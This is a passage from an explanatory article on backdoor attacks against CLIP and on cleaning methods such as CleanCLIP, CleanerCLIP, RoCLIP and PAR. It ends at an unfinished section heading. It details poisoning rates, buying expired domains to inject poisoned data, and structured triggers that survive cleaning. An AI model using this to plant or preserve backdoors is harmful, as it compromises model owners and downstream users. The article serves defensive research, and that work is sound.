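# Do erased associations persist in CLIP? Backdoor removal, data protection and unlearning against adaptive attackers

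## How CLIP stores an association, and what erasing one means

CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pretraining) is a machine-learning model that places images and text in one shared space, with a picture close to a sentence that describes it. OpenAI introduced it in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021) and trained it on 400 million pairs of images and captions from the web. Developers use CLIP and the many models based on it to sort and search images, and as the visual part of larger systems that answer questions about pictures. Nobody checks the training pairs by hand, and the model learns whatever regularities connect the pictures to the captions, including associations that some people don't want it to have.

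Some unwanted links in CLIP are backdoors, false links that an attacker plants between a visual pattern (the trigger) and a concept of the attacker's choosing (the target). The model then matches any image containing the trigger to the target. Other unwanted links are true, such as the one between a private person's face and name. That person may try to keep the model from learning the link by altering photographs before posting them, or may ask the model's owner to remove it after training, which researchers call unlearning. Both kinds of link are associations, meaning that the model has learned to produce nearby vectors for certain images and texts. Often, someone else has a reason to preserve the association or restore it.

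### Two encoders and one loss

CLIP contains two neural networks. The image encoder turns an image into a list of several hundred numbers or more, called an embedding, and the text encoder turns a caption into an embedding of the same length. To compare two embeddings, CLIP rescales both to length one, which leaves only their directions, then multiplies them entry by entry and adds up the products. The result is their cosine similarity, which is 1 if the embeddings point in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles, and −1 if they point in opposite directions.

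Training goes through the data in batches and adjusts both networks to reduce the symmetric contrastive loss:

$$
\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{\exp(s\,u_i\cdot v_i)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}\exp(s\,u_i\cdot v_j)}+\log\frac{\exp(s\,u_i\cdot v_i)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}\exp(s\,u_j\cdot v_i)}\right]
$$

*N* is the number of pairs in the batch, *u*ᵢ is the rescaled embedding of the *i*-th image, *v*ᵢ is that of its caption, and the dot product of the two is their cosine similarity. The index *j* runs over all the captions in the first fraction and over all the images in the second. The logit scale, *s*, sets how much a difference in cosine similarity counts, and is learned along with the model's other parameters. *GARD* (Wang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) also multiplies by a logit scale. *CleanCLIP* (Bansal, Singhi and colleagues, 2023) divides by a "temperature" instead, which is equivalent,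 with *s* equal to one over the temperature. OpenAI capped *s* at 100.

The first fraction is the probability of picking the right caption for image *i* out of all the captions in the batch. The second is the probability of picking the right image for caption *i*. Each logarithm reaches its maximum, zero, only when the matching pair has probability 1, so training pulls an image towards its own caption and away from the other captions in the batch.

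The formula treats an image and a caption as matching if they arrived together, whether or not the caption is accurate. A dog photograph captioned "a photo of a banana" exerts the same kind of pull as a correct pair, and at first a stronger one, because the mismatch makes the loss large. The resulting association has no particular location in the model, so an engineer can't delete it like a row in a table. It is held in the weights of two networks and shows up as a higher cosine than the pair would otherwise have.

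### Zero-shot classification and how researchers score it

CLIP can sort images into categories for which it never received labelled examples, a procedure known as zero-shot classification. The user writes a caption for each category ("a photo of a dog", "a photo of a banana"), embeds the captions, and picks the one whose embedding has the highest cosine similarity to the image. For probabilities, the user scales the cosines and normalises them:

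$$
P(c\mid x)=\frac{\exp(s\,u\cdot v_c)}{\sum_{k}\exp(s\,u\cdot v_k)}
$$

where *u* is the embedding of image *x*, *v* with subscript *c* is the embedding of the caption for category *c*, and *k* runs over all the categories. This is the first fraction of the training loss again, with category captions in place of the captions in the batch. For ImageNet, a standard benchmark with 1,000 categories, OpenAI's researchers wrote 80 caption templates. The captions are the classifier, so anything that moves an image's embedding can change its category while the text side stays exactly as it was.

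Researchers score a backdoored model with two numbers. Clean accuracy is the share of images without a trigger that the model classifies correctly. Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered images that the model assigns to the target. Wang and colleagues leave out images that already show the target, since classifying those correctly is no evidence of an attack. An attacker wants a high ASR and undisturbed clean accuracy, so that the owner notices nothing in ordinary use.

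Both numbers count winners. If the target caption comes a close second for every triggered image, the ASR is zero.

### How mismatched pairs plant a backdoor

Carlini and Terzis (2021), in *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*, were the first to study such attacks on models like CLIP, and they ran two. In the simpler attack, the attacker picks one picture and one wrong category, and adds the picture to the training data with captions about that category. The trained model misclassifies only that picture. In the backdoor attack, the attacker puts the same small patch on many different pictures and pairs them with captions about the target category. The patch is the one thing these pictures have in common, so training can reduce the loss by moving the embedding of any picture with the patch towards the embeddings of those captions.

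An ordinary classifier's labels are fixed, so training on a mislabelled image has to move the image's embedding towards its label. CLIP can reduce the loss on a mismatched pair by moving either the image's embedding or the caption's. Carlini and Terzis wanted training to change the image encoder, so they used a varied set of captions, because changing the response to one patch is easier than changing the embedding of every sentence that mentions a basketball.

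In their model, two random images typically had a cosine similarity of about 0.1. After they poisoned 0.01% of the data, two random images with the patch had a similarity of 0.78, so the patch had largely overridden what the pictures showed.

Carlini and Terzis used very different poisoning rates for their two attacks. To get a single chosen image misclassified, they needed three pairs among 3 million (0.0001%) for a 40% chance of success. For a backdoor, which works on any image carrying the trigger, they used 300 pairs (0.01%) and reached an ASR of about 50% in zero-shot classification. Later papers sometimes give the single-image rate for the backdoor. *Breaking the False Sense of Security in Backdoor Defense through Re-Activation Attack* (Zhu, Liang and Wu, 2024) credits Carlini and Terzis with unveiling backdoor threats in these models and gives 0.0001% as the share of images that suffices.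 *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining* (Huang, Erfani and colleagues, 2025) correctly gives 0.01% for the backdoor, but with an "almost perfect" success rate instead of about 50%. Neither rate holds for CLIP in general, because triggers and training set-ups differ between studies. Bansal and colleagues, using a visible patch and "banana" as the target, poisoned 1,500 pairs in the same 3-million-pair dataset (0.05%) and measured an ASR of 99.94%.

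Carlini and Terzis found little sign that a larger dataset weakens a poisoning attack. Their 300 poisoned pairs worked about equally well whether the dataset had 50,000 pairs or 3 million, although an attack with only 75 pairs weakened once the dataset passed a million. Larger networks were easier to backdoor than small ones. The attack never worked on a version with 1 million parameters and worked every time on one with 30 million.

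Controlling 0.01% of a web-scale dataset is also feasible. The publishers of these datasets usually distribute lists of links rather than the images themselves, so whoever owns a link's domain controls what people later download from it. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023) found that in each of ten recent datasets, more than 0.01% of the data was hosted on expired domains that anyone could buy. A backdoor also does not require an attacker. Huang and colleagues found one that had apparently arisen by accident in Conceptual Captions, the 3-million-pair dataset used in these experiments. They found the same backdoor in a popular model from OpenCLIP, an open-source version of CLIP.

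### A dog, a banana and a logit scale of 100

An invented example shows how the output and the embedding can come apart. Take a model with a logit scale of 100 and only two captions, "a photo of a dog" and "a photo of a banana", and show it a photograph of a dog. Suppose for simplicity that the trigger changes only the similarity to "banana". (A real trigger would usually lower the similarity to "dog" as well.)

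| Image and model | Cosine with "dog" | Cosine with "banana" | Probability of "banana" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog, no trigger | 0.30 | 0.15 | about 0.00003% |
| Dog with trigger, poisoned model | 0.30 | 0.33 | about 95% |
| Dog with trigger, cleaned model | 0.30 | 0.27 | about 5% |

With two captions, the odds of "banana" against "dog" are *e*¹⁰⁰ᵈ, where *d* is the cosine for "banana" minus the cosine for "dog". In the poisoned model *d* is 0.03, so the odds are *e*³, or about 20 to 1, and "banana" gets a probability of 95%. After cleaning, *d* is −0.03 and the odds are about 1 to 20.

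The defence corrects the answer on this image, and on a test set of such images it would reduce the ASR from 100% to zero. But the trigger still raises the similarity to "banana" by 0.12, two thirds of the original increase of 0.18 (from 0.15 to 0.33). This is hard to see in the probabilities because, at a logit scale of 100, nearly all of the change in probability occurs within a few hundredths of the tie at a cosine similarity of 0.30.

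What remains of the backdoor helps an attacker. Without any backdoor, a change to the dog photograph would have to raise its cosine with "banana" by 0.15 before the two captions tied. In the cleaned model, a slightly altered trigger has to add only another 0.03.

### Four meanings of erasure

"Erased" can therefore mean quite different things, and researchers have used it, or similar words ("removed", "purified" and "forgotten"), in at least four senses.

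The least demanding meaning of erasure is that the model's output changes. The model classifies a dog image containing the trigger as a dog, or it stops putting the right name to a face. ASR measures this for backdoors. For unlearning, the usual measure is accuracy on the forget set, the data whose influence should be removed. A changed output is enough for an owner who is worried only about an attacker who will never change the original trigger.

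Erasure can also require that the embedding no longer carry the information. Bansal and colleagues blended a faint trigger into 500 ImageNet pictures and measured how far each picture's embedding moved, using the distance 2 − 2 × cosine, which is 0 for identical directions and 2 for directions at right angles. The average was 1.62 in the poisoned model, 0.57 after CleanCLIP, their method of cleaning by fine-tuning, and 0.4 in a model trained without the poison. The target is 0.4 rather than 0 because the trigger alters the picture, and even a clean model's embedding reflects some of that change. CleanCLIP therefore removed about 86% of the excess. An average distance can still miss information that survives in a particular direction of the embedding, so researchers also train linear probes, which are simple classifiers that detect specific information in frozen embeddings.

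Unlearning researchers more often define success by comparison with a reference model trained from scratch without the forget set. For a backdoor, the natural reference is a model trained without the poisoned pairs. In *Erased, but Not Gone*, Yong, Ong and Chan (2026) prove that a model can match the reference's outputs without matching its internal representations. The theorem alone is weak evidence of leftover memory, because a single example proves it and that example need not involve any memory. For instance, applying the same rotation to every image and text embedding in CLIP changes the embeddings but leaves every cosine similarity the same.

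Their measurements are harder to dismiss, because they use centered kernel alignment, a similarity score that ignores rotations. Yong and colleagues trained ten reference networks on CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten categories, with one category left out. On images of the missing category, a further network trained in the same way scored 0.80 against these references, while the original network, before any unlearning, scored 0.58. After treatment with the unlearning method SCRUB, a network had 0% accuracy on the category, which suggested complete forgetting, but it scored 0.52, so its representation of the category was slightly less like the references than before treatment. These were ordinary image classifiers, not CLIP models, for which the same test requires far more computing. Carlini and Terzis put the training of one CLIP model on 3 million pairs at roughly 100 hours of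 GPU time, and OpenAI's dataset was more than a hundred times larger.

The last meaning is that nobody can restore the association with little effort. *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense* (Min, Qin and colleagues, 2024) took image classifiers that various defences had cleaned to a low attack success rate (ASR) and trained them for five passes over 1,000 images, a few of which carried the trigger. For two of the strongest defences, this recovered an average ASR of about 82% and 85%. Classifiers that had never had the backdoor kept a low ASR after the same training.

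That control is necessary because any capable network will learn a new association from enough examples. Quick relearning is evidence of a remnant only if it is quicker than in a network that never had the association. Dehghani, Piantanida and Shateri (2026), in *Source-Free Class Relearning*, use the same comparison to test unlearning. They try to restore a forgotten class from the released model alone, without any real images, and then apply the same procedure to a retrained reference model. They could substantially restore the class after several unlearning methods, but recovery was greater than in the reference model for only some of those methods.

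It is tempting to arrange the four meanings as a ladder, and I do not think they form one.

The four meanings do not rank neatly from weakest to strongest. A model can match the retrained reference and still learn the erased class quickly, because what it learned about the other classes carries over. A method can also pass the output test by badly damaging the model. UNSIR, another method in the tests by Yong and colleagues, cut accuracy to zero on the erased class and to under 28% on the other nine.

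### When an opponent can adapt

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines an adaptive attack as one that the attacker constructs after the defender has fully specified the defence, limited only by the threat model, which states what the attacker knows and can do. The definition comes from work on adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to fool a finished model. In the same field, *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) calls an evaluation against non-adaptive attacks "of very limited utility". This applies at least as strongly to CLIP, where an opponent has four opportunities to respond.

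An opponent who acts before training needs no access to the model, only a way to put pictures and captions where the trainer will collect them. An attacker who expects the trainer to filter out suspicious pairs can make the pairs less conspicuous. A person who alters photographs before posting them also acts before training and has the same access, but in this case the trainer is the adversary.

*BadCLIP++* (Liang, Jing and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes an attacker who only manipulates data from one who controls the training run and then publishes the poisoned model for others to download. The second attacker has access to the architecture, the weights and every update. Before the eventual owner starts cleaning the model, this attacker can search for a version of the backdoor that ordinary fine-tuning will not remove.

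At inference, the attacker can change only the input, for instance by adjusting the trigger. Zhu and colleagues consider three levels of access. A white-box attacker can read the cleaned model's weights but not alter them. A black-box attacker can only submit images and see the scores, up to 10,000 times per image in the study's experiments. A transfer attacker does neither. They apply known defences to their own models and use those models to prepare the new trigger.

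The attacker's remaining option is to retrain a released model, which requires its weights and the ability to change them. Min and colleagues concede that this is unrealistic for someone attacking a system that another party runs. The objection is much weaker for a deleted name or face, because anyone who downloads the weights already has the copy they want to change. The method of Dehghani and colleagues needs only those weights and the identity of the missing class.

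The advantage of moving last has a simple mathematical core. Let *A*(*d*, *a*) be the attacker's success when the defender chooses method *d* and the attacker chooses method *a*. Then, whatever the methods are,

$$
\min_{d}\max_{a} A(d,a)\;\geq\;\max_{a}\min_{d} A(d,a)
$$

On the left side of the inequality, the defender commits first and the attacker picks the best reply; on the right, the attacker commits first. The attacker does at least as well by replying, because a reply only has to beat the defence already chosen, while an opening move has to work against every possible defence. The inequality doesn't give the size of the gap, and it assumes that whoever moves last can see the earlier choice and has the access to exploit it. White-box studies give the attacker both. *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018) observes that these studies therefore assume, often without saying so, that the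 defender has moved first.

Which side moves last depends on the problem. In *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition*, Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues (2021) studied tools that alter portraits so that face-recognition models trained on them will fail. Once somebody has scraped a portrait, its owner cannot alter it again. The trainer can run the public tool on other faces and train a model to recognize people despite the alterations, or can wait for a better model. Fawkes, a tool with more than 500,000 downloads, appeared in July 2020, and a face-recognition model published in March 2021 defeated it. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues note that the order reverses at inference, because the defender has to commit to a model and the attacker can then adapt to it.

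Like the scraped portrait, a cleaned CLIP model with public weights cannot be recalled. Its publisher can release a better version, but attackers can still try any later attack on the old copies, which the publisher can no longer change. An operator who keeps the weights private can clean the model again after each new attack.

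## Cleaning a poisoned CLIP by fine-tuning, and why some triggers survive

An owner who suspects that a CLIP model contains a backdoor rarely has the resources to retrain it from scratch. The owner can instead fine-tune it, continuing the training briefly on a small set of trusted image-text pairs. *Perturb and Recover* (Singh, Croce and Hein, 2024) estimates that this takes a hundredth to a thousandth of the resources needed for full training. But the owner doesn't know the trigger or the target, so nothing in the trusted pairs shows the model what to unlearn. Fine-tuning can therefore weaken the backdoor only indirectly, by changing weights the backdoor happens to depend on.

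### CleanCLIP trains each encoder on its own

CleanCLIP (Bansal and colleagues) is based on the idea that also training the image encoder on images alone and the text encoder on text alone should weaken the link between trigger and target.

At each training step, the owner draws a batch of clean pairs and makes an altered copy of every image and every caption. For the images, Bansal and colleagues used AutoAugment, a collection of strong distortions. For the captions they used EDA, which replaces words with synonyms, swaps them or deletes them. CLIP's ordinary contrastive loss applies to the original pairs as before. A second loss compares images only with images and captions only with captions:

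$$
\mathcal{L}_{SS} = -\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{\exp(s\,u_i\cdot \tilde u_i)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}\exp(s\,u_i\cdot \tilde u_j)}+\log\frac{\exp(s\,v_i\cdot \tilde v_i)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}\exp(s\,v_i\cdot \tilde v_j)}\right]
$$

As before, *u*ᵢ and *v*ᵢ are the embeddings of image *i* and its caption, and the tilde marks the embedding of an altered copy. The first fraction pulls an image towards its own altered copy and away from the copies of the other images in the batch, and the second does the same for captions. CleanCLIP minimises a weighted sum of the two losses:

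$$
\mathcal{L}_{\text{CleanCLIP}}=\lambda_1\mathcal{L}+\lambda_2\mathcal{L}_{SS}
$$

Both weights are 1 by default.

None of the clean pictures contains the trigger, so fine-tuning can affect the trigger only through what the encoder learns about pictures in general. The distortions may contribute, since an encoder that gives a photograph and its distorted copy nearly the same embedding may also react less to a small patch of noise. This would work only to the extent that the trigger resembles one of the distortions.

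Bansal and colleagues tested the method by fine-tuning the poisoned model they had trained from scratch on 100,000 clean pairs. With the ordinary contrastive loss alone, the ASR for a patch of random noise stayed at 99.8%. With the second loss alone, it fell to 0.9%, but clean accuracy dropped from 19% to 13% because nothing in that loss keeps images close to their captions. With both losses, the ASR was 10.5% and clean accuracy was 18%. The accuracies are low because the model was trained on only 3 million pairs. When they planted the same kind of backdoor in OpenAI's model, CleanCLIP reduced the ASR from 94.6% to 17% and clean accuracy from 58.4% to 57%.

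Fine-tuning also changed the image encoder itself, not only its relation to the captions. A linear probe trained on ordinary ImageNet pictures assigned 89.8% of patched pictures to the target with the poisoned encoder and 3.7% with the cleaned one.

How much the second loss helps depends on how the attacker planted the backdoor. Xun, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *CleanerCLIP*, found that the ordinary loss alone reduced the ASR of a noise patch to 62%, whereas Bansal and colleagues had seen no real reduction. In *Backdoor Unlearning by Linear Task Decomposition* (2025), the ordinary loss alone reduced it to about 14%. Both later studies planted the backdoor by briefly fine-tuning a finished model, while Bansal and colleagues had trained the model on poisoned data from the beginning. The studies also differ in learning rates and amounts of clean data, so the comparison is rough. Still, a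 backdoor installed in five passes over half a million pairs is probably easier to remove than one present from the start of training. Most tests of cleaning methods use backdoors planted by fine-tuning.

Bansal and colleagues also tried training the image encoder as an ordinary classifier on 50,000 labelled ImageNet pictures. For a faint noise pattern blended over the whole picture, this brought the ASR to zero, against 9.8% for CleanCLIP. Yet the trigger still moved a picture's embedding further than it did after CleanCLIP, by an average distance of 0.71 instead of 0.57. (The two ASRs come from different classifiers, since only CleanCLIP still uses captions.)

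### Changing the captions instead

*Robust Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks* (Yang, Gao and Mirzasoleiman, 2023) introduced RoCLIP, which tries to stop the association from forming during pre-training. The trainer keeps a changing pool of captions, about 2% as large as the dataset. On every third pass through the data, each image is paired with the caption in the pool most similar to it, instead of its own caption. A clean photograph of a dog will usually be paired with another caption about a dog. A poisoned photograph of a dog probably will be too, because early in training the model has not yet learned to place it near "banana". The model therefore gets less of the repetition it needs to learn the false pair. RoCLIP also distorts the images and captions throughout training.

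On a million pairs, 150 of them with a backdoor, RoCLIP reduced the ASR from 78% to 0%, but ImageNet accuracy fell from 9.6% to 6.6%. A smaller experiment tested RoCLIP's two ingredients separately. The pool alone reduced the ASR from 42.3% to 0.67%, and the distortions alone reduced it to 0.33%, so either one was nearly enough for this trigger.

Yang and colleagues tested RoCLIP against an attacker who knows about the pool. Such an attacker might pair an image with captions about a similar-looking category, for example a cat with "dog", so that the pool would return the false caption anyway. RoCLIP held up, but the test used attacks on single chosen images, and the attacker adapted only the choice of category. It didn't cover backdoor attacks, in which the attacker can also choose the trigger.

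Xun and colleagues argue that CleanCLIP's text alterations are too mild, because swapping in a synonym leaves a caption's meaning intact. Their method, CleanerCLIP, also fine-tunes a finished model. It keeps both of CleanCLIP's losses and adds a third, which uses two short captions derived from an original. If the original is "a small dog chases a red ball", the factual version keeps the core, "dog chases ball". The counterfactual version replaces the adjectives, the verb or the nouns with random words, and might read "dog chases piano". The added loss pulls the image towards the factual version and pushes it away from the counterfactual one. Because the model's owner doesn't know which word the attacker used, the replacements come from lists of 3,000 terms.

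CleanerCLIP needs these extra captions for only 1,000 to 3,000 images per pass. It lowered the ASR of the noise patch from 1.9% with CleanCLIP to 0.5%. Against BadCLIP, an attack that optimises its trigger to survive cleaning, it lowered the ASR from 70% to 18%. Xun and colleagues used 3,000 images against BadCLIP and 1,000 against the other attacks. A real owner could not choose this way without knowing the attack, but could always use 3,000, which barely lowered accuracy in their tests.

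A more serious problem is that, for blended noise, CleanerCLIP and CleanCLIP mostly just moved the target out of first place. In the paper's own measurements, CleanerCLIP left an ASR of 12.8%, but the target, "banana", was still among the model's ten best guesses for 46.7% of the triggered images, compared with 48% for CleanCLIP. A random ranking of ImageNet's categories would put "banana" in the top ten 1% of the time.

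### Stripes, triangles and watermarks

The triggers in these tests came largely from older work on image classifiers, and several of them consist of random noise. Singh and colleagues tested more regular patterns. They took a version of OpenAI's CLIP whose image encoder is a ResNet-50 (a standard convolutional network) and poisoned it by fine-tuning it on 400,000 image-caption pairs, 2,000 of which had a trigger in the image and a caption about bananas. They then cleaned the model with CleanCLIP, using 250,000 other pairs. Their attacker can only contaminate data and needs no knowledge of the model.

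CleanCLIP left an attack success rate of 14.5% on ImageNet when the trigger was a noise patch and 62.3% when it was a patch of coloured stripes. When the pattern was spread faintly over the whole picture, the rates were 19.5% for noise and 61.8% for stripes. The rate was 48.7% for low-contrast triangles and 42.4% for the word "Watermarked" in red.

Singh and colleagues think the likely reason is the set of distortions CleanCLIP uses, though they don't claim to have proven it. They suggest that the encoder in effect learns to ignore random noise, while stripes remain recognisable after AutoAugment. The standard AutoAugment operations shear, rotate and recolour a picture but don't literally add noise, so this explanation requires that training with them makes the encoder insensitive in a way that carries over to noise better than to stripes.

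Two experiments increased the weight on the image-image and text-text losses, and their results match what this account predicts. Singh and colleagues raised the weight to as much as 1,000 times the default. If those losses could remove the striped patch, the ASR should eventually have fallen, but it stayed roughly constant while clean accuracy dropped. Bansal and colleagues had earlier raised the same weight from 0.5 to 8 on a model poisoned with blended noise, and there the ASR fell steadily with little effect on accuracy.

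In the other experiment, they added stripes to the set of distortions. CleanCLIP then cut the ASR of blended stripes from 61.8% to 0.1% without reducing accuracy, but the ASR of the overlaid word fell only from 42.4% to 34.6%. So CleanCLIP can remove a structured trigger if the owner has guessed its form, but the guess helps little against other forms, and an attacker can invent new ones faster than the owner can list them.

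I'd expect a complete explanation to be messier than this, and some results do not fit.

With a ViT-B/32 encoder (a vision transformer) in place of ResNet-50, CleanCLIP reduced blended stripes to 15.2% but left triangles at 91.4%. If the distortions simply fail to cover stripes, the choice of encoder should not matter this much. Xun and colleagues also tested SIG, which lays a regular wave pattern over the picture. This pattern is no more like random noise than stripes are, yet CleanCLIP reduced it to 10%. Fine-tuning with the ordinary loss alone reduced it to 7.7%, so CleanCLIP's extra losses do not explain that result.

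The results for RoCLIP fit the account even less well. Singh and colleagues adapted it to fine-tuning, on data that still contained the poisoned pairs, and it left an ASR of 75.1% for the noise patch but only 7% for blended stripes. This is a harsh test because RoCLIP was designed for training from scratch, but it does show that regular triggers are not always harder to remove.

The learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights, also mattered a great deal. At half the rate that Singh and colleagues chose for CleanCLIP, the striped patch kept an ASR of 89.1%. At one and a half times that rate, the ASR was 16.8%, but clean accuracy had dropped from 53% to 49.8%. They infer that CleanCLIP cleans only by "destroying the original model" and not through its added losses. That is a fair reading for the striped patch, but as a general claim it conflicts with the experiment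 by Bansal and colleagues, in which the added losses lowered the ASR from 99.8% to 10.5%.

### PAR pushes the model away from its poisoned state

If distance from the poisoned model is what removes a backdoor, an owner can train for distance directly. Singh and colleagues do this in their own method, PAR (Perturb and Recover). The owner keeps a frozen copy of the poisoned model and measures how far the embeddings of clean images have moved from where that copy puts them:

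$$
S_{\text{img}}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\lVert u_i-u_i^{P}\rVert^2 = 2-\frac{2}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}u_i\cdot u_i^{P}
$$

The superscript *P* marks an embedding from the poisoned copy. *S*ₜₓₜ is the same quantity for captions. PAR then minimises

$$
\mathcal{L}_{\text{PAR}}=\mathcal{L}-\tfrac{1}{2}\left(\mathbb{1}[S_{\text{img}}\leq\tau]\,S_{\text{img}}+\mathbb{1}[S_{\text{txt}}\leq\tau]\,S_{\text{txt}}\right)
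$$

where the symbol 𝟙 equals 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. As long as the distance is below the threshold *τ*, training gains by increasing it. Above the threshold that term disappears, and only the ordinary contrastive loss is left to bring images and captions back together. If the model drifts back towards its poisoned state, the push switches on again.

Singh and colleagues set *τ* to 2.15, out of a maximum of 4. This corresponds to an average cosine of about −0.08 between an image's old and new embeddings, or slightly more than a right angle. The contrastive loss rises sharply at first, then falls again once the distance reaches the threshold. The ASR falls in both phases.

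The formula does not guarantee that the backdoor is removed. Reversing the sign of every image and text embedding, like rotating them all together, leaves every cosine between images and captions unchanged. The distance would be 4, well past the threshold, but the backdoor would be intact. Training evidently does not do this in practice, since the ASR falls, but the case for PAR therefore depends on its test results rather than on the formula.

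Those results are better than CleanCLIP's for every trigger in the comparison below, where Singh and colleagues measured ASR on ImageNet after cleaning.

| Trigger | CleanCLIP, ResNet-50 | PAR, ResNet-50 | CleanCLIP, ViT-B/32 | PAR, ViT-B/32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise patch | 14.5% | 6.3% | 6.4% | 0.1% |
| Striped patch | 62.3% | 42.4% | 86.8% | 50.1% |
| Blended noise | 19.5% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
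| Blended stripes | 61.8% | 0.1% | 15.2% | 0.1% |
| Blended triangles | 48.7% | 10.3% | 91.4% | 15.9% |
| Overlaid word | 42.4% | 18.1% | 62.9% | 37.3% |

Small patch triggers are easy for a person to see but apparently harder to remove by fine-tuning than triggers that cover the whole picture. PAR almost eliminates the backdoor when the trigger is full-image stripes, but leaves an ASR of 42% or more when the stripes are confined to a small patch. Bansal and colleagues had already found a similar gap with CleanCLIP. When they cut the clean data to 10,000 pairs, the noise patch kept an ASR of 53%, while blended noise kept only 5.9%.

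The comparison is fair in that Singh and colleagues chose the threshold *τ* to give PAR and CleanCLIP about the same clean accuracy on the model with the striped patch, then kept that value for the other triggers. They also tuned CleanCLIP's settings on the same model. A higher threshold removes more of the backdoor but lowers accuracy more. Raising it removed the striped patch completely on ResNet-50, but on ViT-B/32 a threshold of 2.3 still left 40.6%.

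PAR's lead also comes partly from its learning-rate schedule, which starts high to move away from the poisoned model quickly. With CleanCLIP's schedule, PAR left 25.4% for blended stripes instead of 0.1%, and 51.5% for the striped patch. PAR still did better than CleanCLIP, but the near-perfect result needs both the new loss and the new schedule. *InverTune* (2025) reports that PAR's original settings did not reproduce its published performance with a larger set of 500,000 clean pairs. The lead also varies with the target. When the striped patch pointed to "refrigerator" instead of "banana", PAR left 34.4% and CleanCLIP 37.7%, a gap smaller than the variation between repeated runs of PAR on the banana version.

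#### Retrieval finds what classification misses

Singh and colleagues also tested the models on retrieval, in which a model finds the captions that best match an image. They used images and captions from COCO, a collection of everyday scenes, and counted the attack as successful if the target appeared among the top five captions. After cleaning with PAR, the ViT-B/32 model with the triangle trigger had an ASR of 91.5% on retrieval, compared with 15.9% on ImageNet.

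Part of the gap comes from the looser rule, which counts a target in fifth place. But the correct captions had hardly recovered, since PAR's model ranked a correct caption first for 43.4% of ordinary images and only 2.1% of images with triangles. An owner who had tested only classification would have thought this backdoor was mostly gone.

Even the most successful removal in the table looks less complete by this measure. After PAR had reduced the success rate of the blended-stripes trigger to 0.1% on ResNet-50, the model ranked a correct caption first for 44% of ordinary images and 27.9% of striped ones. Stripes make an image a little harder for any model to recognize, so we would need the same figure for a model that never had the backdoor to tell how much of the drop comes from what remains of it.

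#### What cleaning costs

On ResNet-50, PAR typically lowers clean accuracy by about four points, for example from 57.6% to 53% with the striped patch. Accuracy also fell, from 59.6% to 54.3%, when Singh and colleagues applied PAR to a model without a backdoor. On the larger ViT-L/14, PAR lowered clean accuracy by close to eight points, but it removed the striped-patch backdoor entirely, whereas CleanCLIP left an attack success rate of 84.5%.

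The other drawback is that someone has to certify 250,000 pairs as free of poison, which is probably hard, given that poison got into the original dataset. When just 50 of the 250,000 pairs were poisoned, PAR left blended stripes at 10.7% instead of 0.1%.

Singh and colleagues therefore tried PAR with artificial pairs from SynthCLIP, a dataset whose pictures come from an image generator. On ViT-B/32, 250,000 such pairs reduced the striped patch's ASR to 15.9%, compared with 50.1% for real pairs, and 500,000 reduced it to 3.7%. Clean ImageNet accuracy was also lower, at 50% and 48% against 54.4% for real pairs, so some of the improvement may come from changing the model more, not from using artificial pictures. Ordinary retrieval on COCO, however, was as good as with real data or slightly better. The success of artificial pairs is probably the paper's most useful finding for a model owner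 who has no trustworthy pairs.

### Re-poisoning as an adaptive test

In one experiment, which Singh and colleagues call an adaptive attack, an attacker poisons a model that PAR has already cleaned, and the owner applies PAR again. PAR trains a model away from its poisoned state without specifying where it should end up. The second round could therefore move the model back to its original poisoned state, which also matched images and captions well, and leave the owner with a model that still has a backdoor.

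Singh and colleagues started with a model whose attack success rate was 98.6%, and PAR reduced it to 0.1%. Re-poisoning raised it to 98%, and a second round of PAR brought it back to 0.1%. Clean accuracy fell from 58.6% to 48.2% over the whole process, so an attacker who could repeat the cycle would keep degrading the model even if PAR removed the backdoor every time.

The experiment addresses a reasonable worry about PAR's loss, but it is a weak test of an adaptive attacker. The attacker knows that the owner uses PAR but responds only by poisoning the model again in the ordinary way. Singh and colleagues also ran it only with blended stripes, the structured trigger that PAR already handled best. An attacker would naturally have chosen the striped patch, which had an ASR of 42.4% after a single cleaning.

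The simplest adaptive attacker needs no new technique. PAR's code is public, so anyone can poison copies of CLIP with different triggers, clean each one with PAR, and use whichever trigger survives best. Singh and colleagues describe the patterns they tested as "a very small subset" of the possible ones, yet an attacker trying only those would have found one that still works on about half of all images after cleaning with ViT-B/32.

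An attacker who controls the poisoning run could also optimise the backdoor against PAR itself. The closest attack tested was BadCLIP, which kept an ASR of 30.4% after PAR even though it was not designed to resist it. Liang and colleagues have since tested its successor, BadCLIP++, against ordinary fine-tuning, CleanCLIP and CleanerCLIP. The re-poisoning test also leaves out an attacker who adjusts the trigger after cleaning to reactivate what remains of the backdoor.

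Fine-tuning can even activate a backdoor. *Poison-then-Hide* (2026) describes one in an image encoder that stays dormant until the victim fine-tunes the encoder on clean data for their own task. The attack relies on substitute data for that task, and the paper does not claim that it transfers to arbitrary unrelated tasks. Unlike ordinary fine-tuning, PAR deliberately pushes the model away from its starting point, so it might well disrupt such a backdoor. But an owner who measures the ASR, finds no sign of a backdoor and then fine-tunes for some other purpose would have no reason to measure it again.

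## Backdoors designed to survive cleaning

An attacker doesn't have to try stripes, triangles and watermarks until one of them happens to survive. In 2024 Liang and colleagues published *BadCLIP: Dual-Embedding Guided Backdoor Attack on Multimodal Contrastive Learning*, an attack that uses the clean model itself to find a trigger that fine-tuning is unlikely to dislodge. In its successor, BadCLIP++, the attacker can also steer the training of the poisoned model towards the same end. (An unrelated attack has the same name. Bai, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *BadCLIP: Trigger-Aware Prompt Learning for Backdoor Attacks on CLIP*, attack the step in which users adapt CLIP to a task by learning its prompts.)

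### Why ordinary backdoors fade

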